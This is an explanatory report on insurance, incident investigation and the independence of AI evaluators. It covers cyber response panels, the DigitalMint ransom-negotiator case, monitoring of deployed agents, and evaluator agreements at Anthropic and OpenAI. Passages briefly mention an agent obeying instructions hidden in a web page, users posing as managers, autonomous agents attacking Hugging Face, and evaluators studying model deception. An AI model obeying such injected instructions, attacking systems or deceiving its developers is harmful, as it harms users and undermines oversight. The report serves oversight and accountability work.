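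This applies to a firm that the insurer hires only once. A panel firm hopes for more work, which it could lose by doing a job badly. Suppose a firm expects 60 more jobs of 100 hours each, and the insurer will drop it if it ever catches the firm doing poor work. The firm can save $25,000 by doing one job badly, but it risks the profit on all 60 later jobs.

| Hourly rate | Profit on one good job | Profit on one poor job | Profit on 60 later good jobs | Chance of getting caught needed to deter one poor job |
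|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | $25,000 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| $510 | $1,000 | $26,000 | $60,000 | 42% |
| $550 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 | 8% |
| $600 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $600,000 | 4% |

An insurer that bargains down a firm's rate weakens its own threat to drop the firm for poor work. At $550 an hour, the insurer needs to catch only about one poor job in 12 for the threat to work, which it can do with occasional checks. At $510, it has to catch more than two in five. At $500, the threat has no effect because the firm makes no profit on honest work.

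It is hard to say how close real insurers are to this point. Some response firms complained to Woods and Böhme that insurers' hourly rates were unsustainable. These firms have an interest in higher rates, but the typical 30 percent discount is large. However, a panel firm spends less on finding customers, so it may still make a healthy profit at the lower rate.

The interviews suggest that firms take the threat of being dropped seriously. Investigators who regularly worked for insurers struggled to think of any disputes with them, and Woods and Böhme concluded that firms monitor their own work so that insurers keep hiring them. But when prices are agreed in advance there is little to argue about, so the lack of disputes doesn't show that the investigations were good. Insurers also gave no more work to outside firms whose trial investigations failed to impress them. Nobody has counted how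 many firms have lost work in this way, or checked whether they were the worst ones.

The threat of being dropped probably works best against faults that a lawyer or insurer can easily notice, such as slow replies, inflated bills and quarrels with other firms. A shallow investigation may go unnoticed unless the attackers return, and even then they may have found a new way in rather than used one the firm missed.

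Cheap work can be good enough, though. Many attacks are routine, such as the takeover of an employee's Microsoft email account, and some firms investigate these for a fixed price with automated tools. A good hotline would send these cases to cheap firms and save the expensive ones for difficult attacks. Woods and Böhme recommend that insurers measure the results of investigations and use them to judge the hotline's choice of firms, though they admit this is "easier said than done".

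### The DigitalMint case

An insurer can fail to notice that a ransom negotiator is helping the attackers, as a recent crime shows. Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, a Chicago firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. From April 2023 he secretly helped one gang, BlackCat, while negotiating for five companies it had attacked. All five companies paid ransoms, which totaled $75.3 million, and Martino took a share.

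CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator pleads guilty to extortion scheme* describes how Martino, the negotiator, acted for one victim, a hospitality company. In the chat that the company and DigitalMint could read, he said the company was losing money and offered $1 million. A gang member, following Martino's private instructions, refused and told the company to contact its insurer. The company eventually paid nearly $16.5 million. Martino was later sentenced to 70 months in prison, according to ITPro's *Working with the enemy*. Prosecutors did not accuse DigitalMint of knowing about the scheme.

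DigitalMint says that the client, its lawyers and its insurer had to approve every message a negotiator sent, and that insurers could read the chat logs. *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations* (Thaler, 2026) reports that the firm's own controls found nothing unusual before the Justice Department contacted it in April 2025. This isn't very surprising, since the visible chats looked like hard bargaining. An insurer might have noticed that Martino's clients paid more than similar victims did, but ransoms vary so much that five cases might not have proved anything.

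The case is also a rare example of insurers deciding whether to drop a firm. When DigitalMint told its partners about the investigation in mid-2025, some law and insurance firms warned clients within days not to hire it, according to Claims Journal's *US Probes Ex-Ransom Negotiator Accused of Scheming With Hackers* (2025). Yet in March 2026 DigitalMint told Thaler that the "vast majority" of insurers had remained supportive. The firm gets most of its work through referrals from insurers, lawyers and other response firms, so a general boycott would probably have ruined it.

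DigitalMint gave no figures, and it has an interest in sounding confident. If its account is right, insurers may have blamed Martino and not the firm, which dismissed him the day after it heard of the investigation. One of the firm's founders has since been overseeing every negotiation.

Any decision the insurers made came too late to help the five victims. The threat of losing work gave DigitalMint a reason to supervise its negotiators, but it did little to deter Martino, who was personally making money from the ransoms. An insurer that relies on this threat also needs to know how a firm pays and supervises its staff.

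Some negotiators legally earn more when the ransom is larger. Interviewees told MacColl and colleagues of at least one firm that charged a flat fee for negotiating and also took a percentage of each ransom payment it handled. If the percentage were 5 percent, the firm would earn $50,000 less by talking a $2 million demand down to $1 million.

MacColl and colleagues think insurers have enough power to reward firms that keep ransoms low and punish those that don't. But this is difficult because there is no agreed standard for good negotiation, insurers know too little about how victims and their advisers make decisions, the parties have different interests, and no official scheme accredits specialist ransomware firms. They recommend that insurers set minimum requirements for joining a panel, such as a record of resolving attacks without payment and of working with the police. They also recommend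 that response firms give insurers written evidence of their negotiations and the results. This evidence could expose a lazy negotiator, but Martino could easily have written a convincing account.

### Who gets on the panel

Since insurers can't easily measure quality, they often choose people they know. Critics told Woods and Böhme that the selection of panel firms was opaque and even nepotistic. Insurers relied on trust built at conferences and in earlier business, which they thought was a better guide to quality than a certificate. They may be right about certificates, but a good firm with no contacts will find it hard to join a panel.

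Some response firms hire people with contacts at insurers and brokers. Kroll's *Cyber Insurance Services* advertises a dedicated team for insurers, brokers and lawyers. When Kroll introduced the team, its members included a former head of breach response at the insurer Beazley who had also managed cyber incidents at the broker Marsh. Someone with that background understands what insurers need and probably knows many of the people who choose response firms. Kroll says on one page that it is on more than 50 insurance panels and on another that it is on more than 85.

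A few firms appear on most panels. Woods and colleagues repeated the 2020 count in April 2022. This table shows how many panels each of several leading firms appeared on.

| Firm | Type of work | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullen Coughlin | Law | 19 | 20 |
| BakerHostetler | Law | 14 | 15 |
| McDonald Hopkins | Law | 12 | 14 |
| Lewis Brisbois | Law | 12 | 13 |
| Crypsis (later Unit 42) | Forensics | 18 | 15 |
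| Charles River | Forensics | 16 | 17 |
| Kroll | Forensics | 14 | 17 |
| Arete | Forensics | 6 | 11 |
| Tracepoint | Forensics | 5 | 11 |

The four law firms in the table made up 6 percent of the law firms on the panels but had 38 percent of the places. No other law firm was on more than eight panels in either year. Forensics is more open to newcomers because experienced staff often leave to start rival firms that charge less. The number of forensics firms on at least ten panels rose from eight to ten. One person who watched the workshop claimed that a forensics firm had lost 46 percent of its staff to competitors.

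This concentration strengthens the threat of lost work. If one insurer drops a forensics firm that is on 17 panels, the firm still has the other 16. But if Mullen Coughlin stopped recommending the firm, it could lose work from up to 20 insurers. A few law firms therefore hold much of the power to punish investigators, whom they mostly judge by impression.

It is less clear who would punish a bad law firm. Woods and Böhme heard of no failures by law firms, and suggest this is because legal duties after an attack are easier to identify than a hidden intruder. Insurers may also not have heard about failures that did occur, since lawyers are their main source of information about a case.

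More recent panels suggest that the same firms still get much of the work. Coalition's *Notice of Available Panel Providers*, last updated in April 2026, lists seven forensics firms and four law firms to lead the response. Three of the law firms, including Mullen Coughlin, and three of the forensics firms are also on the *Incident Response Panel* (2025) of Cowbell, another cyber insurer. Cowbell calls its list illustrative and decides case by case which firms to approve.

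### Selling the cure

Forensics firms often install software on a victim's computers to look for intruders. The victim can keep the software after the investigation by paying for a subscription. Three people told Woods and Böhme that more than half of victims did so. One forensics firm had negotiated a deal with the software's maker that let the firm keep everything the victim paid above a fixed price. Woods and Böhme think some firms may accept a loss on the investigation to gain a customer for other products.

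The lawyers interviewed found this unprofessional. Security specialists disagree because they consider it their duty to leave a client better protected. The victim may well need the software, and insurers are usually unwilling to pay to fix the weaknesses that let the attackers in. But the hotel vendor would be taking buying advice from a firm that profits from the sale, in a week when it is likely to accept almost any recommendation.

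These sales also give a firm more to lose if an insurer drops it. If half of its clients subscribe and each subscription earns it $8,000, the sales add an average of $4,000 to its profit on each job. At $510 an hour, a good job then earns the firm $5,000, as much as it would at $550 an hour without the sales. Insurers could therefore pay low rates and still have an effective threat in dropping the firm. However, the firm would earn most of its profit by impressing the client, who may not be able to tell a good investigation from a poor one either.

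### Insurers that own the investigators

Some insurers own response firms. Beazley set up a forensics firm, Lodestone, in 2017, and its current security company, Beazley Security, combines a hotline, technical help and forensic analysis. Coalition's panel lists its affiliate, Coalition Incident Response, first, followed by six competitors in alphabetical order. The affiliate is also the only firm listed for investigating deepfakes.

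Coalition describes its incident-response affiliate as one of several firms that policyholders can choose. The affiliate also sells services such as security assessments and continued monitoring. Channel Dive reported that Coalition bought Wirespeed in November 2025. Wirespeed monitors customers' systems for attacks and responds to them.

Companies that manage other firms' computer systems are unhappy about the new competition. Dustin Bolander, who founded Beltex, told Channel Dive that insurers had always kept such companies out of claims because involving them would be "the fox watching the henhouse". Bolander thinks insurers changed their minds when they saw they could make money from it. Shawn Ram of Coalition replied that no company has more reason to prevent a claim than the one that would have to pay it. Ram added that Coalition never uses data from its security services to give a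 client worse cover or a higher price.

Ram's argument is partly convincing. If Coalition's affiliate saves $25,000 by investigating poorly, and the attackers return through a weakness it should have found, Coalition may have to pay a second claim, which could easily cost more than it saved. An independent firm wouldn't bear that cost. But if the client has switched insurers by then, or the second loss is larger than its policy covers, others will pay for the affiliate's poor work.

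An insurer is also less likely to drop a firm it owns, because it would lose the firm's profits and have to admit that its own investigators did poor work. Having competitors on the panel helps only if somebody uses them, and the law firm on the hotline, which could recommend one, depends on the same insurer for work. If the hotel vendor doubts that it would get impartial advice, it should have an independent firm written into its policy before an incident.

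## Watching the insured company and learning from incidents

If an insurer tests an AI agent only before the policy starts, the agent may soon change in ways the test didn't cover. Suppose that four months into its policy, the hotel vendor raises the agent's limit for issuing a refund without approval from $500 to $5,000, and still allows 100 refunds a day. An attacker who took over the agent could now steal $500,000 a day instead of $50,000. The theft would use up the vendor's $250,000 retention in half a day instead of five days. The premium would stay the same unless the contract provided for a change.

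### What an insurer can ask for during the policy

Repeated testing is the most direct way to check on an insured company. Trout and colleagues propose rerunning performance evaluations and red-teaming about every quarter, with the latest methods of attack, and auditing all of a client's safeguards once a year. Each audit would have two rounds, with time in between for the client to fix any faults found in the first. Without that time, the client would have more reason to hide faults from the auditor. A client that fixed its faults would keep its terms, and one that didn't would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

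An insurer can also monitor the agent at work. Cyber insurers now scan their clients' internet-facing systems all year and warn them about weaknesses, but an AI insurer needs information from inside the client's systems. Trout and colleagues suggest getting it from cloud companies and model developers, which already hold much of it. Their records can show which model version a client uses, whether it has turned off the content filter, which tools the agent calls and whether the human approval steps actually happen. They could also show that a customer-service agent has begun giving financial advice.

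This would cost far less than an audit, but the developer would be supplying evidence for disputes in which its own model might be at fault. Guests' messages also contain personal details, so the insurer should ask for counts instead of conversations when counts are enough.

Finally, the policy can require notice of major changes. A vendor adjusts its agent every week, and if every adjustment needed the insurer's consent, the vendor would either stop improving the agent or ignore the rule. Ignoring it could give the insurer an excuse to refuse a claim. A workable clause for the hotel vendor might look like this.

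| Change | What the vendor must do | What the insurer may do |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the agent's greeting | Keep a record | Nothing |
| New model version | Repeat the performance evaluation before guests use it | Nothing, if the results hold up |
| Developer withdraws the old version at short notice | Tell the insurer and test within two weeks | Lower the limit until the results arrive |
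| Refund limit rises to $5,000 | Get agreement first | Raise the premium or refuse |
| Agent gains access to guests' payment cards | Pay for new red-teaming first | Underwrite the agent again from the start |

### What AI insurers require now

Most of this is still a proposal. In *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, the law firm Browne Jacobson expects that monitoring may become a minimum requirement, as multi-factor authentication did in cyber insurance. Clients without it would get higher retentions, lower limits or no policy.

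The AIUC-1 standard sets the clearest continuing duties. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that a certificate stays valid for its 12 months only if the quarterly tests continue. The standard also calls for logs of an agent's inputs, processing steps and outputs, kept for a suitable period, according to myctrl.tools, which lists the standard's controls. These are conditions of the certificate, so a missed test would affect a claim only if the insurance policy referred to them.

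Other insurers put more weight on the assessment before the policy starts. According to the trade site FF News, Armilla includes an independent certification of the client's AI system with each policy. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the company examines a client's processes for updating and monitoring a model, then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform. The page lists no duty to report a new version or hand over logs later, but a client may have such duties without noticing them. A Chubb leaflet for brokers suggests asking which safeguards an insurer expects and whether they are implicit conditions of cover.

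Jin and Vasserman found that drivers made fewer claims only while the monitoring device was in the car, which is a reason to keep monitoring an insured company after the initial test. But monitoring can also lead to more disputes between the insurer and the insured company. Browne Jacobson expects them to arise over gaps in the logs, alerts that nobody acted on, and known problems that the insured company never mentioned.

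### Two weeks of false promises

Suppose the developer updates its model, and the hotel agent starts telling some guests that they can cancel for free until the day they arrive. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently, and this one still answers quickly and politely, so nobody notices the fault until the hotel chain's accountants ask about the refunds two weeks later. By then the agent has made false promises to 2,000 guests, worth an average of $500 each. The vendor owes the chain $1 million, of which the insurer pays $750,000. If a monitor had caught the fault after one day, the vendor would have owed about $71,000 and the insurer would have paid nothing.

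The first step is to stop the losses. Switching the agent off is the surest way, but it leaves guests without answers. The vendor could instead restore the earlier model version or send all cancellation questions to the hotel's staff.

A hasty repair can destroy evidence, so the vendor should first copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the hotel terms the agent looked up, and record the exact model version. The vendor may not be able to preserve everything. If the agent followed an instruction hidden in someone else's web page, the page may have changed by the time anyone looks, and the model's developer may retire the version that made the mistake.

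The investigator then has to find the cause. These checks, adapted from suggestions by Trout and colleagues, would help separate the possibilities.

| Check | Result | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the guests' questions and the correct terms, without the vendor's software | It still invents free cancellation | The model |
| Run the vendor's full system on the earlier model version | The false promises disappear | The update, or the vendor's failure to adapt to it |
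| Look at the terms the agent retrieved | They were out of date | The vendor's or the hotel chain's data |
| Read the agent's instructions | They told it to do whatever keeps guests happy | The vendor's configuration |
| Read the guests' messages | Some posed as hotel managers | Users, and the weak defence against them |

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt proves little. Twenty attempts will almost certainly reveal a fault that appears in a quarter of answers, but would miss one that appears in three answers per 1,000 about 94 percent of the time. Even 1,000 attempts would miss the rarer fault about one time in 20. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns that uncertain evidence can raise legal costs, especially when a claim depends on proving a defect or negligence.

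The checks may also show that the developer's update and the vendor's failure to test it both contributed to the loss. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, payment of the whole $750,000 then depends on how the policy treats a loss with more than one cause. It could, for example, require the insurer to pay whenever a reasonable check by the vendor would have prevented the loss. Whatever the rule, Trout and colleagues think such an exclusion is unenforceable unless the insurer has required the logs needed to apply it. They also admit that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation. A $60,000 investigation is reasonable for a $1 million loss but not for a $5,000 refund.

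An explanation like "the chatbot hallucinated" is too shallow to prevent the next incident. Trout and colleagues want investigators to record how the system was built, what conditions set off the failure, and whether the agent went wrong in observing, reasoning or acting. They also want investigators to examine the company's decisions, as air-crash investigators do, including whether anyone tested the update or ignored a warning. Studying the model's internal workings might eventually help too, but researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are, and developers are reluctant to give outsiders the access this requires.

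To settle the claim, the insurer's adjuster checks that the policy covers the loss, works out the amount and compares the vendor's conduct with its application. Some policies avoid part of this work. Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, has joined with Munich Re to offer up to €15 million of cover that pays automatically after defined performance failures, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*. Because nobody has to prove negligence, such a policy could pay quickly, but the insurer may never learn what caused the failure.

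### Panels of AI responders

A cyber insurer's lawyers and publicists could handle the angry guests and the hotel chain's demands, but they couldn't repair the agent. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that AI insurers approve technical responders in advance, under agreements like those with cyber forensics firms. In July 2026 they called this capability "nascent" and advised insurers to encourage people to start response firms where none exist. They expect either new specialists or existing cyber firms to take on the work.

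The closest example of an AI failure investigator on the cyber panels described earlier is Coalition's affiliate, which investigates deepfakes. But investigating a fraud that someone commits with AI takes different skills from finding out why a company's own agent failed. Public bodies have begun to offer guidance. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has published a conceptual framework for extending a company's existing incident response to AI failures.

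For now, the hotel vendor should make sure its policy names an incident responder, just as it would name a cyber investigator. The vendor will also need help from the developer's engineers, who know the model best but have an interest in blaming the vendor's configuration.

### Why investigators stopped writing reports

An investigator writing a good account of the hotel incident would report that the vendor skipped a test and recommend testing every new version. That account would help the hotel chain's lawyers if the chain sued the vendor. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents, a process called discovery. A report may be exempt if the investigators wrote it to help a lawyer advise the client or prepare for a lawsuit. This is the main reason lawyers hire the investigators after a cyberattack, though courts don't always accept that the report is exempt.

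Woods and colleagues studied what this does to investigations. After the first 29 interviews, which dealt mainly with how insurers choose response firms, they held 40 more, including 23 with lawyers. They approached the heads of data-security practices at the biggest American law firms to also hear from lawyers outside the insurers' panels. They listed the steps lawyers take to protect confidentiality, then searched each transcript for passages that supported or contradicted each step. The lawyers indicated they wouldn't join an online workshop, so the researchers sent them a written summary for comment.

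Most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports. One said that when a lawsuit was likely, the easiest answer to give the other side was "I'm sorry, we don't have one." Another got written reports in about 75 percent of cases before a court ruling over a breach at the bank Capital One, and in fewer than 25 percent afterwards. An investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

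When investigators did write a report, some lawyers edited it line by line over a video call or replaced it with a legal memo. One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could say that "the server was vulnerable". Most lawyers wanted recommendations given aloud or on slides, because a written list of fixes suggests that the client should have made them earlier.

Insurers mostly went along with this. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5 percent of claims. Leaving damaging findings unwritten also protects the insurer, which pays if its client loses a lawsuit. A "passionate minority" of underwriters objected that without reports they couldn't learn which safeguards worked. Regulators had largely given up asking for reports.

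The percentages come from individuals' recollections, and the study did not measure whether victims with written reports suffered fewer later attacks. Most of the lawyers thought that clients act on spoken advice just as readily, though a sizable minority disagreed. Some also said that investigators' recommendations were obvious or were sales pitches for their own products. Security staff made the good point that a written report helps them get money for repairs from their own managers. Even if the victim acts on spoken advice, other companies learn very little from an investigation that nobody writes down.

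The same caution could undermine the testing that AI insurers want. After a "terrible" test of a client's defences, one lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft. If an insurer demands a red-teaming report every quarter, its client has to produce four documents a year that a claimant might obtain.

### How anaesthetists learned from lawsuits

Malpractice insurers faced a similar problem and helped produce one of the best-known successes in medical safety. In the early 1980s anaesthesiologists were 3 percent of insured American doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid for patients' injuries, and their premiums rose sharply. Their professional society began collecting insurers' files on finished cases. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how volunteer anaesthesiologists visited the insurers, read the files and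 filled in a standard form. Other specialists then reviewed their judgments about the cause of each injury. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

Researchers found patterns in the files that were too rare for any one hospital to notice. The first 900 claims included 14 cases in which a young, healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Staff responded appropriately each time, but six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. The researchers suspected that ordinary heart massage didn't get enough blood to the brain in these patients, and advised giving adrenaline early. They also found that breathing problems caused a large share of deaths and brain injuries. The society's standards committee considered this evidence when it required devices to measure blood oxygen and confirm that breathing tubes were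 correctly placed.

Death and brain damage fell from 56 percent of anaesthesia claims in the 1970s to 31 percent in the early 1990s. Premiums also fell substantially, which suggests a real improvement rather than just an increase in claims for minor injuries. Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia dropped from about one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000 over roughly the same period, and that insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the recommended practices.

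It is unclear how much of this the project caused. Cheney says that closed claims can suggest explanations but can't test them, and that the monitoring standards might have come without the project. Meanwhile, other work was under way. Eichhorn, in *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation*, recalls that the foundation's first newsletter in 1986 covered closed claims, patient monitoring and grants for safety research. Holzer (1989), writing as a liability insurer of more than 5,000 doctors in the Harvard system, gave the foundation much of the credit in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*.

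Still, the project learned useful lessons from lawsuits, while cyber insurers mostly didn't. The biggest difference was probably timing, because reading a claim's file after the claim had closed could no longer help the patient's lawyers win it. The files were also full of evidence, such as anaesthetic records, staff statements, expert opinions and summaries of testimony. Few cyber incidents end in a lawsuit, and the lawyers' caution leaves little in the file afterwards.

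The project also removed the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers, so that nobody could trace an entry back to its source. The doctors' society paid the project's full cost and had the standing to turn findings into rules. Doctors owned many of the insurers that first opened their files, according to the APSF Newsletter's *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986). These owners had an interest in safer practice as well as lower premiums.

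AI insurers can copy much of this, but they can't wait as long for claims data. An anaesthesia claim usually took about five years to close and enter the database. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI agents go through a cycle of development, use and learning in about eight months, so a five-year-old claim would involve technology about seven cycles old. Lessons about company habits, such as skipping tests after an update, should last longer than lessons about a particular model.

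### Remedies for AI, and what each would cost

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report before they settle a major claim. But the report could become evidence against the insurer's own client. Suppose a guest sues the hotel vendor for an amount that would cost the insurer $3 million, and a frank report would raise the guest's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The report would cost the insurer $600,000 on average. An insurer with 100 similar clients, each with expected claims of $120,000 a year, would recover that sum within a year if the report's lessons reduced claims by 5 percent. With only ten such clients, it would need a 50 percent reduction. Small insurers will therefore have little reason to ask for frank reports, even where the whole market would gain from them.

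Insurers could reduce the cost by requiring the report only after the lawsuit ends, as long as the vendor preserves its logs until then. Woods and colleagues suggest starting with minor incidents that are unlikely to reach court. That is easier to accept, but it leaves out the worst failures, and a lawyer may misjudge which incidents are minor.

Insurers would learn more from incidents if they shared claims data. Trout and colleagues want a common database that would record the type of system, the model, the harm, the estimated loss and any known causes. American antitrust law already lets insurers pool claims data, and in 2021 major cyber insurers formed a company, CyberAcuView, to do so. The usual obstacle is that insurers would rather keep an advantage over their rivals. Claims may also be harder to anonymise than they were in anaesthesia, because a strange failure by a well-known company's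 chatbot is easy to recognise even without the company's name.

A database of claims also needs figures on use, which the Closed Claims Project never had. Suppose a database holds 200 claims involving one model and 50 involving another. If the first handled 100 million conversations and the second 10 million, the second produced two and a half times as many claims per conversation. Model developers could supply the figures on use. But neither they nor their customers are likely to volunteer near misses that could embarrass them, so Trout and colleagues think governments will have to require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, though much of that information will go only to the authorities.

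Legal protection for reports would address the lawyers' worry. If claimants couldn't use an investigator's findings, the hotel vendor could write down what went wrong and share it. But Woods and colleagues point out that people harmed by a careless company would then find it harder to prove their case. A law could reduce this problem by protecting the investigator's conclusions but not the logs, so that an injured guest could hire another expert to examine the same evidence. Woods and colleagues suggest pairing any protection with a duty to collect, document and share specified facts, since a protected company may still prefer not to write a report.

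They also raise the possibility of public investigators, like those who examine plane crashes in the United States. Such a body wouldn't depend on the insurer or the vendor for income, and the law could keep its findings out of lawsuits. It would need public money and would have to choose its cases, so it probably wouldn't investigate an incident as small as two weeks of false promises about hotel cancellations.

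## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

Firms that test AI systems before an accident are rarely as independent as a public investigator. The company being tested usually chooses them and decides what they may see, and it often pays them too. If the hotel vendor spends $15,000 on a test of its agent, the testers know that the vendor will decide whether to hire them again next year.

For any such arrangement, it helps to ask who selects the evaluator, who pays, who grants access to the system, and who may publish the results. The table gives the usual answers for five arrangements. The entries refer to developers, but most apply equally to a deployer such as the hotel vendor.

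| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Developer | Evaluator, as far as the contract allows |
| Licensed verification organisation | Developer, from a government list | Developer | Developer, under the licence rules | Depends on the law |
| Insurer hires an evaluator | Insurer | Insurer, which can add the cost to the premium | Applicant, to get the policy | Insurer, which has little reason to |
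| Industry fund | The fund, perhaps by lot | All developers, through a levy | Developer, under the fund's rules | The fund |
| Government | A public body | Taxpayers | Developer, unless a law compels it | The public body |

Arrangements can be mixed, so an insurer could choose the evaluator and leave the vendor to pay, for example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a combination of charitable donations and payments from developers currently supports most organisations that assess AI.

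### Shopping for a pass

Letting a client choose its evaluator can do harm even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose the hotel agent is unsafe, and each of five evaluators has an 80 percent chance of noticing. If the vendor must accept the evaluator it is assigned, the agent has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the vendor can instead try one evaluator after another until one passes the agent, and show its customers only that report, the chance rises to 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. The vendor would spend at most $75,000.

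Lenient evaluators make this worse, because they pass more clients and so win more business. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people who move between auditing and the AI industry to wait before starting their new jobs.

### The 2026 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

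Developers of the most capable models used to keep tight control over what outsiders could publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the early work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and others gave it some non-public access and free computing but made no formal commitments. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over what to include from evaluators' reports in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could post it.

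The next month, autonomous OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work. One principle was that developers should get time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

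Anthropic brought in six METR employees in October. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings without permission, though Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

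METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, which will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Most of Goodfire's findings are for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, so Goodfire is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

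These are the main terms for four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with some exclusions | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material |
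| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Under those limits, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

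Other critics concentrated on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Her remarks appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no settled standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves individual members of some research teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

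The argument grew sharper within three weeks, when Alex Meinke, a research leader at Apollo, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had reduced the scope of the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were still going on, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The episode shows that an evaluator can criticise its host in public, but also that much still depends on the host after the contract is signed.

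### Evaluators who take no fee

Transluce is unusually open about money. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot. OpenAI will cover the computing and supply devices and desks. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Coverage of METR's agreement with Anthropic mentions no fee, and Anthropic says evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

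An evaluator that charges nothing still needs income, and some of it may come from developers' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 percent of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional personal donations. Transluce had received nothing directly from any developer and had never carried out a paid evaluation, though its policy allows both. It holds no shares in developers, and nobody with a significant financial interest in a developer may evaluate that developer's systems.

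Those are good rules, and a donor who works at Anthropic may well want Anthropic examined closely. Still, more than a third of Transluce's money came from people employed by two of the companies it might have to criticise. If those donors stopped giving, Transluce would have to replace them or shrink. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, and most people who heard only that would not guess that it relies on these donors.

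Access can also create dependence without any payment. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a longer assessment, and its staff could realise, without any threat, that a harsh first report might make the second visit harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may hold back criticism to keep their access, because developers take part voluntarily and can decide who sees their future models. Anthropic compares its METR agreement to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or decline to renew them.

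### Licensing the evaluators

Under several American proposals, the government would license private evaluators and developers would choose among them. The government would set safety outcomes, and the evaluators, called independent verification organisations, would certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball has defended a version that the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

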